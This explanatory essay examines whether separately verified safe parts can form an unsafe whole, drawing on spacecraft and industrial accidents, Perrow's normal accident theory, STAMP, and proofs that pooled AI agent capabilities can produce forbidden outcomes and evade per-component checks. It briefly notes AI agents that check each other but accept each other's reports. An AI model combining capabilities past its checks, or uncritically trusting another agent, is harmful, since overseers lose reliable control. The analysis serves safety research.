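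Records of spacecraft in flight provide more evidence against Leveson's claim. Lutz and Mikulski, in *Operational Anomalies as a Cause of Safety-Critical Requirements Evolution*, examined 189 critical reports of unexpected behaviour on seven spacecraft, of which 44 led to changes in the flight software. Engineers changed only the code in 15 cases, fixed the design in 9, and added new requirements in 11. The other 9 included faulty patches and unclassified cases. Seven of the new requirements dealt with rare events, and four made the software compensate for hardware problems. They rarely corrected earlier requirements that had been wrong.

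This differs from what Lutz found in testing, but both results can be right. She and Mikulski suggest that testing had already removed most defects in the requirements. The errors that remain after a check depend on which kinds the check catches, so the share that comes from requirements varies with the stage at which someone counts. The way engineers fix a problem also doesn't always reveal its cause. They can't replace a broken sensor on a distant spacecraft, for example, so they may rewrite the software instead.

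### Hindsight and missing successes

After an accident, it's easy to describe an omission as a missing requirement, because anyone can think of a requirement that would have prevented the accident. Prokop's example is the F-22 fighter, whose computers crashed in 2007 when the aircraft crossed the International Date Line on their first deployment. Someone could have written a requirement for the software to handle the crossing, but she wonders whether a realistic test would have been a better way to find the problem.

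Lutz and Mikulski (2004), in *Ongoing Requirements Discovery in High-Integrity Systems*, point out that engineers of complicated systems keep discovering requirements after deployment. So a missing requirement doesn't always mean someone was careless. Prokop tried to allow for this by asking whether a project could reasonably have known about each problem in advance. Her teams answered no for 9 incidents, all of which also involved missing code. That leaves 13 incidents, or 24% of the set, in which code was missing and someone could reasonably have known to add it.

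Prokop calls this judgement highly subjective, and the 737 MAX shows why. Her teams put it among the 9, which she describes as projects that "did everything they should have". That is hard to reconcile with the international panel's findings.

The choice of incidents also affects the results. Prokop's teams included every incident they could find with credible documentation, which probably favours spectacular losses that led to a public inquiry. About 90% of the incidents are from aerospace, where engineers test code heavily. Her teams attributed 6 of the 49 aerospace incidents to programming errors, but 4 of the 6 others, which include the Therac-25 and a failure at Amazon's cloud service. Six incidents are too few to prove much, but they are a reason to be cautious about applying the aerospace figures to ordinary software.

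None of these data sets includes the systems that worked. Many successful spacecraft must have flown with incomplete requirements, and many with coding errors that never mattered. Without counting them, we can't say how likely either kind of flaw is to cause an accident. Lutz's comparison of dangerous and harmless errors comes closest, but engineers found all of those errors before launch, so it can't show how often such errors cause a loss in flight.

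### Is "dominant" justified?

The answer depends a lot on what we count. The table gives a strict and a loose reading of three of the data sets.

| Data set | Strict reading | Loose reading |
|---|---|---|
| HSE, 34 incidents | 44%: inadequate specification | 64%: also counts changes after the system went into service |
| Prokop, 55 incidents | 24%: missing code that someone could reasonably have foreseen | 82%: everything except programming errors |
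| Lutz and Mikulski, 44 software changes | 16%: new requirements for rare events | 45%: all new requirements and design fixes |

The loose readings are too generous. A change to a working plant can go wrong because someone did the work badly, and Prokop's 82% includes operators sending the wrong command. Even on the loose readings, one of the three figures is below half. The strict readings are probably too harsh, since a requirement can be missing even if nobody could have foreseen the need for it.

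These data don't establish that requirements and interfaces are the dominant source of software-related accidents, if "dominant" means most. HSE's 44% and Prokop's 40% are both less than half, and "almost all" has far less support. The data better support the claim that requirements problems are more common than coding mistakes in the accidents people have studied. Missing code outnumbers programming errors by 22 to 10 in Prokop's set, and specification problems outnumber design and implementation problems by about three to one in HSE's.

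A minority this large is still a serious problem for anyone who checks parts separately. Better checking could have caught the Titan's wrong constant, because there was a correct value to compare it with. But in most of Prokop's 22 cases of missing code, the specification probably contained nothing to check against, so the software could have passed every test of its written requirements and still caused the accident.

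## Can it be proved that safe parts may form an unsafe whole?

Accident records leave room for doubt. After a spacecraft is destroyed or a reactor overheats, someone can argue that a part was faulty and that a better inspection would have found the fault. A mathematical example removes this doubt, because we can assume that every part is perfect and then work out what happens when the parts are combined.

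### Two capabilities and one rule

Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, gives what is probably the smallest example of safe parts forming an unsafe whole. He writes about AI agents that pool their tools, and uses "capability" to mean anything an agent can do or obtain.

Suppose there are two capabilities, u₁ and u₂, and one forbidden outcome, f. The only rule is that u₁ and u₂ together produce f. Neither capability does anything alone.

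To find out where a set of capabilities leads, start with the set and look for rules whose conditions all hold. Add whatever those rules produce, then look again, and stop when nothing new appears. The result is the *closure* of the starting set. For a starting set A, Spera writes it cl(A) and defines it as the smallest set that contains A and to which the rules add nothing. He counts a set as safe if its closure contains no forbidden outcome. In the example:

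cl({u₁}) = {u₁}

cl({u₂}) = {u₂}

cl({u₁, u₂}) = {u₁, u₂, f}

The rule needs both capabilities, so it applies only in the third line, where it adds f. {u₁} and {u₂} are therefore each safe, but their union is not. This means the safe sets are not *closed under union*: combining two of them can give a set that isn't safe. This one example proves that safety, defined this way, is not compositional.

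The laptop example has the same form. Let u₁ be deleting the photographs on the laptop, u₂ closing the cloud account, and f losing the photographs. Each time, the woman correctly judged the closure of a single capability.

The example depends on a rule with two conditions. Suppose instead that every rule had only one, like "whoever has the key can open the door". An agent would then reach anything new through a chain of rules starting from one of its capabilities. If two agents pooled their capabilities, each chain would still start from something one of them already had, so that agent could have followed it alone. So cl(A ∪ B) would equal cl(A) ∪ cl(B), and two safe sets would always combine into a safe one. Checking the parts separately is enough as long as no rule needs something from one part and something else from another.

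### Minimal unsafe sets

In this model, adding a capability never stops a rule from applying, so an unsafe set stays unsafe whatever we add to it. We therefore need to list only the *minimal unsafe sets*, which become safe if we remove any one member. The example has two, {u₁, u₂} and {f}. A collection of capabilities is unsafe exactly when it contains a minimal unsafe set, so Spera proposes computing the list once and checking the pooled capabilities of any group of agents against it.

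A minimal unsafe set can have any number of members. If f needs u₁, u₂ and u₃, then every pair is safe and only the three together are dangerous, so checking every pair would miss the danger.

These sets also show what it takes to make separate checks sufficient. Suppose the inspectors pick at least one member from each minimal unsafe set and never allow any part to have it. Then no combination of approved parts can be unsafe, because it will always lack at least one member of every minimal unsafe set. Spera therefore overstates the case when he writes that checking components individually gives no guarantee "regardless of how carefully those components are designed". A strict enough ban does give a guarantee, but it also rules out harmless combinations, as it did for the electrical cabinet.

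### How much of the paper holds up?

Spera calls the effect "not a new mathematical observation" and points to older work in logic and to computer security, where people have studied for decades how an intruder can gain access by combining permissions. He claims that the application to AI agents is new, as are several other theorems. He has a commercial interest, since he works at the company Minerva CQ and his paper declares a provisional patent on its methods.

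His method for checking one given set is sound and fast. A program keeps a counter for each rule, starting at the number of conditions in that rule. Whenever a capability becomes available, the program subtracts one from the counter of every rule that needs it. When a counter reaches zero, the rule applies and its results become available too. The program handles each condition at most once, so its running time grows only in proportion to the length of the rulebook.

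Spera's own definitions give a fast way to check whether a given set is a *minimal* unsafe one, although he also claims that this problem is "coNP-complete", meaning that no known method stays fast as the problem grows. The check computes the closure of the set and confirms that it contains a forbidden outcome. It then leaves out each member in turn and confirms that the forbidden outcome disappears. For a set of 20 members, that means computing a closure 21 times, and each computation is quick.

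However, listing all the minimal unsafe sets can be slow. Imagine 20 pairs of capabilities, where either member of a pair supplies that pair's ingredient and all 20 ingredients together produce f. Picking one capability from each pair gives a minimal unsafe set, so there are 2²⁰ such sets, which is more than a million.

The paper's central example contradicts one of its other theorems and a step in the proof of another. The first is a law of diminishing returns, under which a capability never adds more to a large collection than to a small one. But u₂ adds only itself to an empty collection, while it adds both itself and f to a collection that already has u₁. The second theorem is meant to map everything a system could safely gain. In proving it, Spera argues that any capability a system can safely add must be the last missing condition of some rule. But a system with no capabilities can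 safely add u₁, and the rule would still be missing u₂. These mistakes don't affect the central example, which anyone can check by hand, but they are a reason not to rely on the rest of the framework as it stands.

Spera also looked for joint dependencies in practice. He reports that 42.6% of 900 recorded sequences of tool use from two public benchmarks contained at least one step that needed several earlier results together. The share was 47.4% in ToolBench and 36.5% in TaskBench. In his example, a program planning a trip to Paris can work out the best price only once it has the traveller's profile, the available flights and the available hotels.

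For ToolBench, an automated rule identified the dependencies. Two people labelled a tenth of the sequences by hand and mostly agreed with each other, but their agreement doesn't measure how often the rule agreed with them. Spera accepts that the rule may have counted too many or too few dependencies, and plans to repeat the study on two more benchmarks.

If the figure is accurate, it suggests that tool-using agents often fall outside the easy case, in which every rule has one condition and separate checks are enough. It does not measure danger, since joint dependencies include things nobody wants to forbid, such as finding the best price for a trip. Spera says the result doesn't show that any safety incident occurred.

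### Two harmless agents and a number

In Spera's example, neither part contains anything forbidden. Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, prove a similar result for agents that send each other messages. Each of their agents has a number and is either a sender or a receiver. A sender sends its number and stops. A receiver runs a dangerous program if it gets a message containing its own number, and otherwise stops. Every agent is harmless alone, because a sender runs no programs and a receiver gets no messages. But if sender 7 is put together with receiver 7, the receiver gets its own number and runs the dangerous program.

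(The published proof has a small slip. The receiver stops before the message arrives, and by the paper's definitions a stopped agent can't receive anything. Having the receiver take one harmless step first repairs it.)

Suppose a regulator wants a list of approved agents such that two agents are safe together exactly when both are on the list. Sender 1 is safe with receiver 2, and sender 2 is safe with receiver 1, so all four must be on the list. But sender 1 and receiver 1 are dangerous together, so no such list can exist. The regulator could still ensure safety by banning every receiver, but that would reject many harmless pairs.

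A receiver does contain the dangerous program, so reading its code could reveal the danger, but running the receiver alone would show nothing wrong. Mars Polar Lander's software was more like a receiver than like u₁ or u₂. It had to contain the command to shut off the engines, and that command did no harm until a misleading signal arrived from the legs.

### Splitting a safety goal among the parts

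If separate checks fail because the specifications leave out interactions, engineers may be able to write better specifications. Black and Koopman tried this for cars, with a method that starts from a safety goal for the whole vehicle and derives goals for the subsystems that affect it.

Rushby, in *On Emergent Misbehavior*, summarises the idea. Let G be the goal that the car does not collide with anything. "Collision" has no meaning for the brakes, the steering or the accelerator considered alone, so the engineers look for local goals g₁, g₂ and so on that those parts can meet. If G can be fully composed from them, then

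G ⇔ g₁ ∧ g₂ ∧ … ∧ gₙ

where ∧ means "and", and ⇔ means that one side is true exactly when the other is. If G is emergent, the local goals leave something out, and the engineers have to add an unknown element X:

G ⇔ g₁ ∧ g₂ ∧ … ∧ gₙ ∧ X

They then try to make X as small as possible. For a car, X might include the condition that nobody pulls out in front of it when even perfect brakes couldn't stop it in time.

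Black and Koopman tested this on an implementation of a semi-autonomous car, using run-time monitors to check whether the whole car met its goal and whether the subsystems met theirs. Sometimes the car violated its goal and no subsystem monitor detected a violation, so the subsystem goals did not fully add up to the original one. But the subsystem monitors did detect other violations, and monitoring at both levels exposed some errors that human testers might have missed. Testing one vehicle can't establish how large the gap between the subsystem goals and the original goal usually is, but it does show why it is worth keeping the subsystem checks and adding one for the whole system.

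Rushby thinks the scheme is too simple because it rests on "an impoverished view of how local goals compose when components interact", and the word "and" does leave out how parts respond to one another. *Composing Safe Systems* (Rushby, 2011) describes the usual alternative, *assume-guarantee reasoning*. Engineers prove that part A does p as long as its surroundings do q, and that part B does q as long as its surroundings do p. When they connect the two, each becomes the other's surroundings, and the pair does both p and q.

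This would work for the electrical cabinet. Its power supply could come with a guarantee that it is off whenever the door switch reports an open door, assuming the report is true and prompt. The door switch could come with a guarantee that its reports are true and prompt. If two inspectors, working separately, confirmed these guarantees, the cabinet would obey its rule. So separate proofs about the parts can together prove that the whole is safe.

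The hard part is making the assumptions and guarantees match. Rushby writes that designers who work in ignorance of each other would need "prescience (or good fortune)" to choose the right ones. The people who knew the lander's leg sensors would never have guaranteed what its software assumed about their signal. In 2011, Rushby considered it infeasible to guarantee the safety of critical systems by reasoning about their parts in this way, and gave this as the reason the FAA certifies complete aircraft and engines, not components. But an agency can certify a complete aircraft without ever receiving a complete account of one of its functions, as happened with the 737 MAX.

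### Rules that nobody wrote down

All of these proofs start from known rules. That is reasonable in mathematics, where the author chooses the rules, but an engineer has to discover them.

Rushby describes two ways to miss one. The first is to leave a property off the list, as his engineers did with S because they never thought of it. If they had tried to verify S, they would have found the problem. But S may only make sense for the finished system, as "collision" does, so people who think in terms of brakes and steering may never think of it.

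The second is an interaction that nobody anticipated. Engineers verify that A and B together achieve P, and that A and C together achieve Q. When they connect all three, C disturbs A and B, and P no longer holds. The Überlingen collision, which Rushby lists among his examples, fits this pattern because the controller and TCAS would each have kept the aircraft apart without the other.

Engineers can reduce the number of unknown interactions by isolating the parts. On modern aircraft, several systems share computers and networks, and *partitioning* prevents a fault in one from spreading to the others through the shared equipment. Rushby warns that faults can still spread physically, and cites Concorde's tyres and fuel tanks. In the crash near Paris in 2000, debris from a burst tyre struck the wing and a fuel tank ruptured. A diagram of the aircraft's data connections would not have shown the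 path from tyre to tank.

Software can help find missing rules. Rushby (2011) analysed a device with two identical controllers that receive the same input, and a checker that raises an alarm if their outputs differ, a design that seems to protect well against random faults. He used a model checker, a program that searches through a system's possible behaviours, to look for cases where the device would give a wrong output without an alarm. It found four kinds.

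In one of them, both controllers work perfectly, but the part that distributes the input sends them different values, and the two calculations happen to give the same wrong answer. Rushby points out that the distributor could be as simple as a solder joint. If the joint weakens the voltage, one controller may read it as a 1 and the other as a 0. Having the checker compare the inputs as well as the outputs solves the problem.

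But the search could find this only because Rushby's model allowed the distributor to fail. For simplicity, he assumed that the checker never fails, so searching the model could not have revealed a danger from a broken checker.

Spera's way of finding rules has a similar gap. He extracts joint dependencies from records of what agents have done, so he will miss harmful combinations that no agent has yet tried. The records also leave out harms that happen outside the tools, like the loss of the woman's photographs weeks after the agent had finished. Writing a rule against that loss requires knowing what the storage company does with closed accounts, which is a small example of why plans that act on the open world are hard to model.

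His model also leaves out some kinds of rule. In it, adding a capability can never make an unsafe set safe, so every part of a safe set must be safe too. The batch reactor breaks this rule, because catalyst with enough cooling water is safe and catalyst alone isn't. An analyst could get around this by listing "no cooling" as a capability, but only after realising that the cooling matters. The model leaves out the order of events as well. The closure of a set is the same whichever capability comes first, but the reactor's safety depended on what had already happened when the computer froze the controls.

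Finally, the proof doesn't show how often safe parts form an unsafe whole. One counterexample refutes the claim that safe parts *always* make a safe whole, whether one combination in three is dangerous or one in a billion.

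## Are accidents in complex systems inevitable?

The sociologist Charles Perrow made a bolder claim than Spera in *Normal Accidents* (1984). He argued that in some technologies, including nuclear power, small failures will eventually combine in ways nobody foresaw, however hard people try to prevent it. He thought society should abandon some of these technologies and shrink or redesign others.

The theory grew out of the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. Perrow wrote a paper on the accident for the presidential commission that investigated it.

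### Three Mile Island

The plant's reactor heated water in a closed loop. Heat from that water turned water in a second loop into steam, which drove a turbine. According to *The Nuclear Accident at Three Mile Island*, by the President's Commission, the pumps feeding the second loop stopped just after four in the morning, probably because water had leaked into an air system that controlled some of the valves.

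The safety systems shut down the turbine within two seconds. The reactor's water heated up and expanded, so a relief valve opened to let off pressure. After eight seconds, control rods dropped into the reactor and stopped the nuclear reaction. But the radioactive material in the core still gave off about 6% as much heat as before, so it needed cooling.

Emergency pumps started, but a closed valve blocked each of the two pipes leading from them. A maintenance tag covered one of the two lights that showed the valves were closed, and nobody knows why the operator missed the other. The relief valve should have closed after 13 seconds but stuck open. A control panel light showed that the power holding it open had gone off, so the operators assumed the valve had closed. In the first 100 minutes, the reactor lost more than a third of its cooling water.

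No instrument showed the water level in the reactor. The *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* from the NRC, the American nuclear regulator, explains that the operators judged it from the level in the pressurizer, a connected tank that controls the pressure. That level was rising, at first because the water was expanding and later because steam from water boiling in the reactor pushed more water into the tank. The gauge reading made it look as if the reactor had too much water when it was running short.

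Emergency injection pumps then began adding about 1,000 gallons of water a minute. The operators cut this to less than 100, because their training had taught them not to let the pressurizer fill up. Someone closed a backup valve at 6:22, more than two hours after the leak began. By then the top of the core was out of the water, and about half of the core eventually melted. The NRC estimates that the two million people living nearby received an average radiation dose of about one sixth of that from a chest X-ray.

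Perrow counts four failures. *Book Review*, a university course guide to his 1984 book, lists them as the loss of the cooling pumps, the closed valves, the stuck relief valve and the misleading light. He says operators would have handled any one of them easily by itself.

The commission's findings complicate this count. The commission concluded that the closed valves, which an operator opened after eight minutes, added to the confusion but had no significant effect on the outcome. The light was also an unusual failure, because it correctly showed the signal sent to the valve when the operators needed to know the valve's position. The aircraft signal that showed the position of the pilot's lever instead of the position of the wing flaps had the same defect.

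### Complexity and coupling

Perrow explained the accident by two properties of the plant. *Interactive complexity* is the degree to which parts can affect each other in unplanned or invisible ways. *Tight coupling* is the absence of slack, so that a change in one part quickly affects others. In *Accidents, Normal*, an encyclopedia article summarising his theory, Perrow gives examples of every combination:

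| | Simple ("linear") interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| **Loose coupling** | assembly line | university |
| **Tight coupling** | dam | nuclear power plant |

A failure in the middle of an assembly line will not interact unexpectedly with a failure near the end. If part of a dam gives way, people can understand what is happening but may be unable to stop the rest from collapsing. A university is full of unexpected interactions, which Perrow says it values, but it can find another teacher when one is absent or reverse a bad decision. A nuclear plant has unexpected interactions and little slack, so its operators may not understand what is happening and have little time to find out.

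Perrow uses the term *system accident* for an accident in which several failures interact in ways nobody anticipated. He also calls it a "normal accident" because, even if such accidents are rare, the possibility comes from how the system is built and trying harder does not remove it.

*Perrow's 'System Accidents'*, a short web commentary, points out that complexity and tight coupling can't cause an accident by themselves, because they are standing conditions and an accident is an event that something has to set off. For Perrow, the trigger is a set of failures, often small ones. He thinks some failures will always happen because nothing people build or run is perfect.

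By contrast, Leveson's component interaction accidents can happen without any failure. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009), in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, criticise Perrow for building failure into his definition of an accident. His view is closer to Leveson's than this criticism suggests, because he counts faults in designs and procedures as failures too. But his theory has little to offer on the laptop photographs, where the agent, the woman and the storage company all did what they were supposed to do.

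### When a safeguard adds danger

The usual defence against failure is *redundancy*, a spare part or second safeguard in case the first one fails. Suppose a seal fails once in 100 uses. If two seals fail independently, both will fail once in 10,000 uses. But if whatever destroys the first seal also destroys the second one time in ten, both will fail about once in 1,000 uses, or ten times as often.

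The space shuttle Challenger, which NASA lost in 1986, had two rubber seals in its booster joints. Leveson and colleagues say the first seal's failure led to the second's. They add that the spare seal made managers more willing to launch in the cold, because they believed the shuttle would survive if the first seal failed.

A safeguard can also cause an accident directly. At the Fermi reactor in Michigan in 1966, according to Dulac and colleagues, a piece of zirconium that engineers had installed as an extra safety feature broke off and blocked the flow of coolant, and part of the core melted. The misleading light at Three Mile Island was also a safeguard. Perrow says in his 1981 article *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* that the plant installed it after the relief valve had failed once before.

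Perrow concludes that every safety feature adds to the complexity that causes system accidents. Dulac and colleagues accept his examples but reply that redundancy is the only engineering remedy he considers. Engineers can also replace a dangerous material, remove unnecessary connections, or shape plugs so that nobody can connect the wrong wires. These measures often make a system simpler.

This criticism is right about the book's main argument but unfair to Perrow's later summary, where he recommends redesigning dangerous systems to make them simpler and more loosely coupled. The two sides mainly disagree about how much such redesigns would sacrifice. Dulac and colleagues think simpler designs can usually achieve the same basic goals. Perrow expects "massive redesign and accompanying inefficiencies", and cites Canadian reactors that are reportedly more forgiving than American ones but far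 less efficient.

Charles Perrow's own account of Three Mile Island shows that coupling is partly a design choice. The steam generators in that type of plant could boil dry in two or three minutes, while other firms' designs allowed 15 or 30. The design that dried out faster let the reactor keep running when the turbine stopped, which saved money.

### Organisations with good records

Another group of researchers, including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, studied *high-reliability organisations*, their term for organisations that do dangerous work with few accidents, such as aircraft carriers and American air traffic control. These organisations give safety a high priority, train people thoroughly, learn from mistakes and have several people check important tasks. On a carrier, at least three people control the setting of the gear that stops a landing aircraft.

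Carriers also seemed to solve a problem that Perrow thought had no clear solution. A system that is both tightly coupled and complex needs central control, because events move fast and only the people at the top can see the whole system, but it also needs local control, because only the people closest to the equipment can make sense of a strange combination of small failures. Carriers have a strict chain of command, yet even the lowest-ranking sailor can abort a landing.

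Leveson and colleagues reply that letting any sailor call off a landing works because the sailor can only make the safer choice. An aircraft that breaks off its landing at sea usually has empty sky around it. At a busy airport, pilots who broke off a landing have come too close to aircraft taking off from a crossing runway. Letting anybody stop an operation is safe only if stopping is safe, and in the batch reactor it wasn't, because the computer froze the controls at the wrong moment.

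Their main objection is that the admired organisations are not tightly coupled. Air traffic control divides the sky into sectors and a flight into phases, and limits what passes between them. Controllers keep aircraft far enough apart that there is usually time to correct a mistake. In peacetime a carrier can delay or divert its aircraft. If this is right, the organisations' good records support Perrow's view of coupling. Perrow agrees about air traffic control, which he says became less tightly coupled once separation rules and narrow routes were feasible.

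However, Leveson and colleagues list TCAS, the onboard collision-avoidance device, among the things that help keep aircraft separated, and at Überlingen its instructions conflicted with the controller's. Air traffic control normally has a lot of slack, but most of it was gone that night before TCAS issued its instructions. A system that has been decoupled can become tightly coupled again when equipment is out of service.

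Some researchers also question how good the safety records are. Roberts counts an organisation as highly reliable if it could have failed catastrophically tens of thousands of times and did not. Dulac and colleagues object that nearly every organisation would pass this test, since one can imagine a disaster at almost any second of a dangerous job. They add that landings on aircraft carriers have a relatively high accident rate.

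The lessons may not transfer to newer technology either. La Porte and a colleague say the organisations they studied had "nearly full knowledge" of the technical side of their work. Engineers' knowledge of the space shuttle was far less complete. Dulac and colleagues report that it flew with more than 3,000 waivers, which allowed flights despite an unresolved potential problem, and that after two decades engineers still did not fully understand why foam came off its fuel tank.

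### Did people know beforehand?

Kroll and colleagues reject the idea that disasters are freak combinations of events, citing Challenger as a counterexample. A few engineers had warned repeatedly about launching in the cold, but the launch went ahead because of pressure at NASA and its contractor.

Perrow agrees with them about several major disasters. He says Challenger, Bhopal, Chernobyl and the Exxon Valdez oil spill were not system accidents, because designers, managers and workers made large mistakes that they could clearly have avoided. That leaves Three Mile Island as the important case, and people had received warnings there too.

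In 1977 an engineer named Michelson sent the NRC a report describing how operators might cut back the pumps injecting cooling water and damage the core, as later happened at Three Mile Island. That September it nearly happened at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant with similar equipment from the same manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox. A relief valve stuck open and the operators cut back the pumps, but the reactor was running at only about 9% of capacity and they found the valve in time. One of the manufacturer's engineers wrote a memo proposing that the company warn other plants. The memo circulated inside the company for months, and the company sent the warning only after Three Mile Island.

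Perrow argues that a warning like this stands out only in hindsight. Utilities sent the NRC about 2,000 reports a year about events that might affect safety. Some of the manufacturer's experts also feared that leaving the pumps on would fill the pressurizer. Their fear was reasonable, because the instructions issued after the accident proved dangerous at another plant and the experts had to revise them.

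This is a better defence of the people involved than of Perrow's claim that nobody could have prevented the accident. The memo identified the action that mattered. According to the commission, the accident would have been a minor inconvenience if the operators had left the pumps running. So an organisation that handled its warnings better could have prevented this accident, but it might still have been unable to prevent every such accident, which is what Perrow's theory is about.

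### Which claims can be tested?

The word "inevitable" claims less than it seems to. If a plant has the same chance p of a serious accident every year, independently of other years, then its chance of at least one accident in n years is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a plant has the same chance of an accident every year, however small, the probability of at least one accident approaches certainty over time. If the annual chance is 1 in 1,000, the probability of an accident within 1,000 years is about 63%. If it is 1 in 10,000, the probability is about 10%. An accident is inevitable in the long run at both plants, but the second is much safer. The useful question is whether people can keep reducing the annual chance, and Perrow argues that in some systems they can do so only up to a point.

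In 1981 Perrow made a forecast that might have tested this. He counted at least sixteen earlier serious accidents or near accidents at American nuclear plants and expected about sixteen more over the next five years, or roughly one for every 25 years that a plant operates. But "near accidents" is too vague a category to settle the question. The NRC still calls Three Mile Island the most serious accident in the history of American commercial nuclear power. Chernobyl exploded in 1986, within the five to ten years of "grace" that Perrow had allowed, but he did not count it as a system accident.

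Leveson and colleagues also argue that if complex, tightly coupled industries are the dangerous ones, they should have the most accidents. Yet no nuclear weapon has ever detonated by accident, airliners crash very rarely, and mining, which Perrow considers fairly simple, has killed many people. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because Perrow predicts more *system* accidents and says that ordinary accidents, in which a component fails, are far more common everywhere. Their example of dangerous manufacturing in oil refineries and chemical plants doesn't count against him either, since he lists chemical plants among the complex, tightly coupled systems.

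Their stronger objection is to how Perrow placed industries on his chart. He admitted in a footnote that he might have inferred an industry's coupling from a rough idea of how often it had accidents. If so, the chart can't be used to predict accidents, because he based it on how often they happened. Leveson and colleagues suggest rating individual designs by their actual features, since two plants in the same industry can differ greatly. Perrow reports that Wolf and Berniker (1999) did something like this for petrochemical plants and that their results supported his theory.

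In *The limits of normal accident theory*, Andrew Hopkins makes some of the same complaints. He says that the theory covers only a very small category of accidents, defines its terms badly, and appears to be wrong in parts. Perrow would accept the first point. The second is more serious, because without a clear way to measure complexity and coupling, anyone can change a system's classification after an accident.

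Hopkins also objects that attempts to improve Perrow's theory by adding group interests and power end up replacing it. The political scientist Scott Sagan made an addition of this kind. He studied accidents and near misses in the American nuclear weapons system to see whether Perrow or the high-reliability researchers explained them better. According to Perrow, who was not a neutral judge, Sagan found the high-reliability theory inadequate. Sagan found that groups within the system put their own interests ahead of safety, and that people often failed to learn from accidents. Leveson and colleagues call his collection of near misses masterful, but say it can be read as evidence of either luck or good defences. Both theories are compatible with the fact that no weapon detonated.

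John Downer, another sociologist, thinks some accidents are unavoidable for a different reason. He calls them *epistemic accidents*, which happen because a well-founded belief about a technology turns out to be false. His example is Aloha Airlines Flight 243, a Boeing 737 that lost part of its cabin roof in flight in 1988. Gaps in engineers' knowledge can be enough to cause such an accident, even without complex interactions. This idea also explains why a well-run organisation may do worse with new technology than with old. It is hard to test, because after any accident people will disagree about whether the false belief was reasonable.

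Perrow changed his mind after the year 2000 computer problem. Many people had feared that computers unable to handle the new date would fail together and bring down power, banking and transport. Many systems did fail, but the failures stayed isolated. Perrow partly credits repairs made beforehand, but he also concluded that the world was less tightly coupled than many had thought.

Small failures can combine and defeat safeguards, as they did at Three Mile Island. Experience also supports the claim that redundancy can add danger, but not that it usually does. Researchers can test whether complex, tightly coupled designs have more system accidents than others, provided they measure complexity and coupling before looking at the accidents. In practice, they can't test the claim that a particular technology will eventually have a catastrophe, because no period without one is long enough to refute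 it.

### Complexity and coupling in AI systems

Several recent papers apply Perrow's ideas to AI. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) uses them to explain how an organisation can produce a dangerous outcome through decisions that each look reasonable. It adds that applying the theory to a particular AI deployment requires an account of the relevant interactions. Calling the laptop and its cloud storage "complex", for example, would not reveal that they held the only two copies of the photographs. The arrangement wasn't tightly coupled either, since the storage company waited weeks before clearing the account. The delay didn't help because the woman didn't know anything was wrong.

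*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) uses Perrow's work to distinguish between risks that develop in a simple chain and risks that involve feedback and cascading effects. It recommends traditional risk management for the first kind and, for the second, methods such as STPA, the hazard analysis built on Leveson's STAMP model. This division is sensible if the kind of risk is known in advance, but a risk may look like a simple chain until an unforeseen interaction occurs.

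*Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) uses "strong coupling" in a slightly different sense from Perrow's. It means that AI agents are so similar, and trust one another so much, that one agent's error spreads to the rest. If one AI agent checks another but tends to accept what the other tells it, the pair resembles the two seals on Challenger more than two independent safeguards.

*Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) predicted that normal accidents would become more common as AI components made systems harder for operators to understand. It also claimed that any system will produce such accidents at a large enough scale, whereas Perrow thought that most systems avoid them. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) suggested that researchers might someday turn theories of this kind into quantitative principles for delegating work to AI systems.

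Dietterich (2018) sided more with the high-reliability researchers in *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations*, arguing that wherever errors could be catastrophic, the people and the AI system together must function as a high-reliability organisation. The practices he had in mind come largely from places such as aircraft carriers and control centres, where the technology changed slowly and people understood it well. An organisation that replaces its AI model every few months would need another way to gain that understanding.

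## How is a whole system analysed for hazards, and does it work better?

Perrow doubted that people could foresee every dangerous interaction in a complex plant. Leveson thinks they could foresee many more than they do now if they analysed the plant differently. Her method, STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis), is based on her accident model, STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes).

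### Controllers and what they believe

In STAMP, accidents result from inadequate control. A *safety constraint* is a condition on the whole system's behaviour that must hold to avoid a hazard, such as a minimum distance between aircraft. A *controller* is whatever enforces the constraint, such as a pilot, a program, a company or a government agency. Leveson and Thomas give the example of airlines that choose their own routes and landing times. Even if every crew flew well, too many aircraft could arrive at Heathrow at five in the afternoon. Air traffic control prevents this by enforcing a constraint that no single airline can.

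Controllers form a hierarchy. Air traffic controllers instruct the crew, the crew instruct the aircraft's automation, and the automation moves the brakes and wing flaps. Commands go down the hierarchy, and information about the results, called *feedback*, comes back up. Pilots may refuse an instruction if they think it would endanger their aircraft, so analysts also have to consider what happens when a command isn't followed. Sometimes drawing the hierarchy is enough to reveal a flaw, such as two controllers being able to give one aircraft conflicting orders with no way to settle the conflict, which happened at Überlingen.

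Every controller relies on a *process model*, its picture of the state of the thing it controls. In a person this is a set of beliefs, and in a program it may be a few stored values. Feedback keeps the picture up to date. Pilots using a flight simulator at the University of Graz often broke its pedals, though identical pedals in the real aircraft did not break. A real aircraft's nose dips slightly as it comes to a stop, but the simulator's software did not reproduce the dip. Without this cue, the pilots couldn't tell that they had braked enough, so they pressed longer and harder.

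A controller with an outdated process model can reason correctly and still give a harmful command. Leveson illustrates this with the 2014 explosion at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, in the Netherlands. Workers had replaced the catalyst in a reactor and were warming it up with liquid ethylbenzene. Everyone believed that ethylbenzene did not react with the catalyst. Scientists had once shown this, but the catalyst's composition had since changed, and nobody had repeated the tests.

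The operators thought the reactor was starting up too slowly, so they added heat. But the ethylbenzene and the catalyst were reacting and producing gas. A protective device then closed the gas outlet to keep liquid out of the exhaust system, and the pressure rose until the reactor exploded. Leveson says the safety devices worked as designed. The operators ignored alarms, but they had expected them during a start-up. The plant had too few sensors to detect the hot spots in the reactor, and no instrument showed how fast the temperature was rising. Adding heat would have been a sensible response to a slow start if nothing in the reactor could react.

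The woman with the full laptop also had an outdated process model, because she did not update her idea of the cloud storage after her first approval.

### Four steps on an aircraft's brakes

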